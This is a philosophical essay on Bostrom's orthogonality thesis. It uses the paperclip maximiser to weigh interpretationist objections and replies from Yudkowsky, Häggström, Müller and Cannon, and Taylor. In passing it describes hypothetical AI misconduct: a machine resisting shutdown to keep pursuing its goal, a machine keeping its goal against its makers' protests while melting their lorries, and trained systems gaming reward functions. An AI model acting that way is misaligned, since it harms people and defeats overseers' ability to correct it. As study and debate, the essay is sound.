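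David Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. This would support the thesis by suggesting that no amount of knowledge forces an agent to change its goals. But Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he also suggested that the thesis might hold for systems with no beliefs or desires. He pointed out that engineers might be able to build an "optimization process" to pursue any final goal, even if the process was so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to either.

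Something without desires can still have a final goal in the thinner sense of "goal" that some philosophers use. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts a system as having a goal if ascribing the goal helps us predict, understand or control what the system does. He follows Daniel Dennett in requiring no deeper inner state, and he thinks the patterns in a system's behaviour are there whether or not anyone interprets it. A chess program has goals in this sense, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps moving towards or returning to.

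Dung also describes a more demanding sense of having a goal, in which a system represents how good different outcomes are and works out which action would lead to the best one. If a press that used to make paperclips now makes buttons, a machine that plans this way to make paperclips will stop using the press once it finds out, whereas a machine that has only learned a habit may carry on for some time. Neither sense requires the goal to be worth having.

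### An argument in six steps

Nobody appears to have published a developed argument from interpretation against the orthogonality thesis, but we can assemble one from parts that philosophers have defended separately:

1. An agent has a final goal only if the best interpretation of the agent ascribes that goal to it.
2. The best interpretation of an agent never gives it only worthless final goals.
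3. Making paperclips is a worthless final goal.
4. So no agent, however intelligent, has making paperclips as its only final goal.
5. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a highly intelligent agent could have making paperclips as its only final goal.
6. So the orthogonality thesis is false.

Davidson, Lewis, Dennett and Williams would accept some version of step 1. People who identify desires with feelings, or with representations that exist regardless of how an interpreter would understand them, would reject it.

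It is harder to find anyone who accepts step 2. Davidson comes closest, because he denied that a creature could have thoughts if we could never understand it in terms of our own beliefs and values. Lewis and Williams held only that worthless goals count against an interpretation. Other interpretationists may not go even that far. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas 2023) discusses Timothy Williamson's view that we should interpret agents as knowing as much as possible, and defends a related view that we should interpret them as having the best dispositions to gain knowledge. Neither standard directly concerns what an agent wants, so a paperclip machine that knew everything about steel could meet both very well.

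Williams would probably accept step 3, but a Humean who thinks all reasons depend on what we already want would reject it. Step 5 follows from one of Bostrom's own examples. He could use the words "more or less" to make an exception for paperclips, but he would then need one for sand, pi and every other worthless goal, which would leave little of the thesis.

Most objections to the thesis are of a different kind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects it on the grounds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may be true of every animal, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't build an intelligence that works differently.

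Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The argument from interpretation relies instead on a claim about what it is to have a goal, and whether it succeeds depends on how strictly we interpret the principle of charity.

### If strangeness only counts against an interpretation

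If charity is a presumption, as most of the literature suggests, then step 2 is false. Suppose an interpreter gives an interpretation 50 penalty points for ascribing a worthless final goal, and 1 point for each possible situation in which the agent would have to believe something against its evidence. (Nobody has proposed such a scale, but it makes the structure of the problem clear.) Suppose also that we could explain a machine's behaviour either by a desire for paperclips or by a desire for approval combined with odd beliefs in some situations. If the second explanation requires odd beliefs in only ten situations, it gets 10 points and the first gets 50, so we should say that the machine wants approval. If it requires them in a thousand, we should say that the machine wants paperclips. However large the penalty for a worthless goal, some machine could behave in a way that gave the alternative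 a larger one, unless the penalty were infinite, which would make charity a ban on ascribing such goals.

Greater intelligence usually makes the presumption against strange goals easier to overcome. A machine that can read letters, redesign furnaces and haggle with merchants can show its goals in many more ways than a toy that bends wire. Charity should therefore make us more willing to ascribe strange goals to clever machines than to stupid ones, whereas Bostrom's critics need it to make us less willing.

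The presumption also doesn't have to give way often. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, they only have to be compatible in some environment. For the goal of making paperclips, the weak version would survive this objection if one machine, in one environment, showed clearly enough that it wanted paperclips.

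There is still a small limit on which utility functions we can ascribe. Let *n* be the number of paperclips in the part of the universe that a machine can affect, and *m* the number in galaxies so distant that it can never affect them or learn about them. Its utility could be *n* + *m*, or it could be *n* − *m*, in which case it would want fewer paperclips in those galaxies. If one option yields 500 paperclips within reach and another yields 300, the first is better by 200 on both utility functions, whatever *m* is. So the machine would make the same choices with either.

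Lewis's presumption against arbitrary exceptions favours *n* + *m*. Unless something else about the machine favours *n* − *m*, an interpretationist should deny that the machine wants *n* − *m*, even though that function is consistent and the machine's behaviour maximises it. This rules out some combinations of intelligence and final goal, but it gives us no reason to expect any machine to behave differently.

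### If strange goals are impossible

If charity forbids outright the ascription of bizarre preferences, nothing the factory machine did could show that it wanted only paperclips. We would have to ascribe to it a less bizarre goal and some very odd beliefs, or say that it had no goals. Neither description would change what the machine does. If it wants its makers' approval and no protest can convince it that they disapprove, it will go on melting the company's lorries. It will also go on melting them if it has no goals but still gets round every obstacle to making paperclips.

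Yudkowsky argues that someone could build such a machine, whatever we say about its desires. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. We would also remember to eat, and we could do scientific research if it would lead to more paperclips later. So the calculations needed to make paperclips are no harder than those we already do for other purposes, and a machine could do them without being offered any money.

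In *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument about tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop making them when they notice that the cubes are boring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for any mind that could work out how to make cubes for money, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations lead directly to action.

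An interpreter could distinguish the two minds by ending the payments and seeing which one stopped. A ban on ascribing worthless goals would keep him from saying that the other wanted cubes for their own sake. But as Yudkowsky and Soares remark about calling an AI's goal arbitrary, "Rude words don't change the practical situation." The ban wouldn't prevent anyone from connecting the calculations to the machinery.

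Yudkowsky might agree with part of what a strict interpretationist would say. In the Arbital article he suggests thinking of a paperclip maximiser as made up entirely of factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. On this view, it doesn't think that paperclips are good, so it doesn't disagree with us about what is good. A strict follower of Davidson could conclude that it has no values, and Yudkowsky could accept this without being any less worried about the maximiser.

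Dung discusses a similar move in moral philosophy. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. This doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence that could state all the moral truths would want to act on them, because these philosophers usually accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by their conclusions. They say only that she isn't making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips hasn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

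### Could it be intelligent without wanting anything?

The best rejoinder is that a ban would stop us from calling the machine intelligent, as well as from ascribing a goal to it. When we call the machine intelligent, we mean that it foresees power cuts, knows where to find cheap wire and chooses good ways of getting it. In saying this, we ascribe beliefs and ends to it. If we can't interpret the machine as having any ends, perhaps we can't describe it as intelligent either, and it doesn't belong anywhere on Bostrom's graph.

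Common definitions of intelligence support this. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who measures a thing's intelligence by how likely its actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. By this definition, a machine that wanted nothing would have no intelligence. Bostrom's definition has a similar consequence, since reasoning about means and ends requires having ends.

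But if intelligence requires ends, and a machine that outwits steel merchants is intelligent, we can equally conclude that it has ends. The rejoinder works only if we are more confident that nothing could want only paperclips than that such a machine would be intelligent. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence.

Dung accepts that a system can't plan unless it has goals in at least the minimal sense. But he judges whether a system has goals by its behaviour, so he would say the machine both plans and has goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) likewise emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires. It would be strange if a simple creature could want food but a machine that could run a factory couldn't want paperclips.

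A defender of the thesis could also stop using the word "intelligence". Armstrong suggests in *General purpose intelligence* that "efficiency" would be a better term. We can measure a machine's efficiency at making paperclips without interpreting it. Suppose we try two machines in a hundred factories, and one makes a million paperclips a year on average while the other makes ten million. The second is more efficient, whether or not either machine wants to make paperclips.

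Bostrom could then say that, for more or less any way of scoring outcomes and any level of efficiency, some possible system would bring about high-scoring outcomes at that level of efficiency. Charity does not bear on this claim, because it is about possible behaviour. The rejoinder may give Bostrom a reason to change his wording, but it does not lessen the reason to worry about what a paperclip machine would do.

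### Stepping back from a goal

Müller and Cannon also think the word "intelligence" causes trouble, but for a different reason. They argue that people use it in two senses when they warn that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The AI is supposed to escape our control because its general intelligence is like ours but greater. It is supposed to be able to have any goal because intelligence is instrumental, meaning it is only the ability to find good ways to achieve whatever goal one already has.

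Müller and Cannon say that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point, and let the child win. Similarly, someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up. A chess program that never considers anything beyond the board is no threat to humanity. To become a threat, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning.

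Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider whether to change its goal, but would need some standard for deciding. Suppose the factory machine expects to make another 10 million paperclips if it keeps its present goal, and none if it switches to protecting woodland. It currently judges options by the number of paperclips, so it will keep its goal.

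Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts its goal, and offers to create and look after 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal, but does so for the sake of paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, it had only ever wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do, rather than to make as many as possible. He is interpreting the machine by its dispositions, much as Lewis would. But if we always reinterpret agents this way, nobody can give up a final goal because they have found a better one. Yet a woman who loses interest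 in her stamp collection and becomes a nurse may have valued the stamps for their own sake.

If final goals can change in this way, some intelligent machines might give up making paperclips. But Bostrom's thesis requires only one possible machine that doesn't. Dung argues that a superintelligence could be able to reconsider its goals yet have no motive to change them. He supports this with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to score as highly as possible on a reward function they choose. This works with more or less any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in video games by going round in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such a wide variety of reward functions to train a system that could do almost anything.

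Müller and Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, and that a powerful instrumental AI could do a great deal of damage. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from interpretation. An AI can reject the goal of making paperclips only if it first had that goal, so they have to assume that ascribing the goal to an AI would sometimes be correct.

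### Where beliefs end and values begin

To place an agent on Bostrom's graph, we have to separate its goals from everything else about it. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this is possible. She argues that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs, which change as they become more intelligent, and values, which stay the same. But she doesn't think that superintelligent machines would all come to share one set of values, let alone ours.

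One of her arguments is that we can trade beliefs for values without changing what an agent does. Suppose the factory machine is deciding whether to buy wire now or wait. Here are two interpretations of it:

| | If steel gets dearer | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First interpretation: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of buying now | 10 | 2 |
| Value of waiting | 4 | 6 |
| Second interpretation: probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
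| Value of buying now | 5 | 2 |
| Value of waiting | 2 | 6 |

The second interpretation doubles the odds that steel will become more expensive and halves the value of every outcome in which it does. Buying has an expected value of 6 and waiting 5 on the first interpretation, compared with 4 and about 3.3 on the second, so the machine buys on either one. Taylor argues that intelligence probably affects an agent's values, since it clearly affects the agent's beliefs and we can exchange beliefs for values in this way.

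She points out that Yudkowsky makes a similar exchange in his story about the aliens, replacing a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about who will pay for them.

But an interpreter can use the machine's evidence about steel prices to choose between the two interpretations, just as he could use Karla's weather forecast. Charity about beliefs can therefore help us draw the distinction Bostrom needs between beliefs and values. In this case, interpretationism supports the orthogonality thesis.

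Another of Taylor's arguments is harder to answer. As agents become more intelligent, they often change the concepts they use to describe the world, and their goals may depend on the old concepts. Suppose the machine starts with an office worker's idea of a paperclip, then learns a lot of physics and discovers how to make hooks of a few hundred atoms that could hold together sheets one atom thick. Like the schoolboy who had never added very large numbers, the machine may have had no disposition that settled whether these hooks are paperclips. If it decides that they are, we could say either that it has found out what it wanted all along or that its goal has changed.

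If learning often forces an agent to make decisions like this, its final goal is not entirely independent of its intelligence. This is a problem for what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the thesis, the claim that it is no harder for an intelligent agent to have a goal than to work out how to achieve it. But the machine doesn't have to end up with a more sensible goal. For example, if it decides that the hooks are paperclips, it may melt down the lorries to make hooks too small to see.
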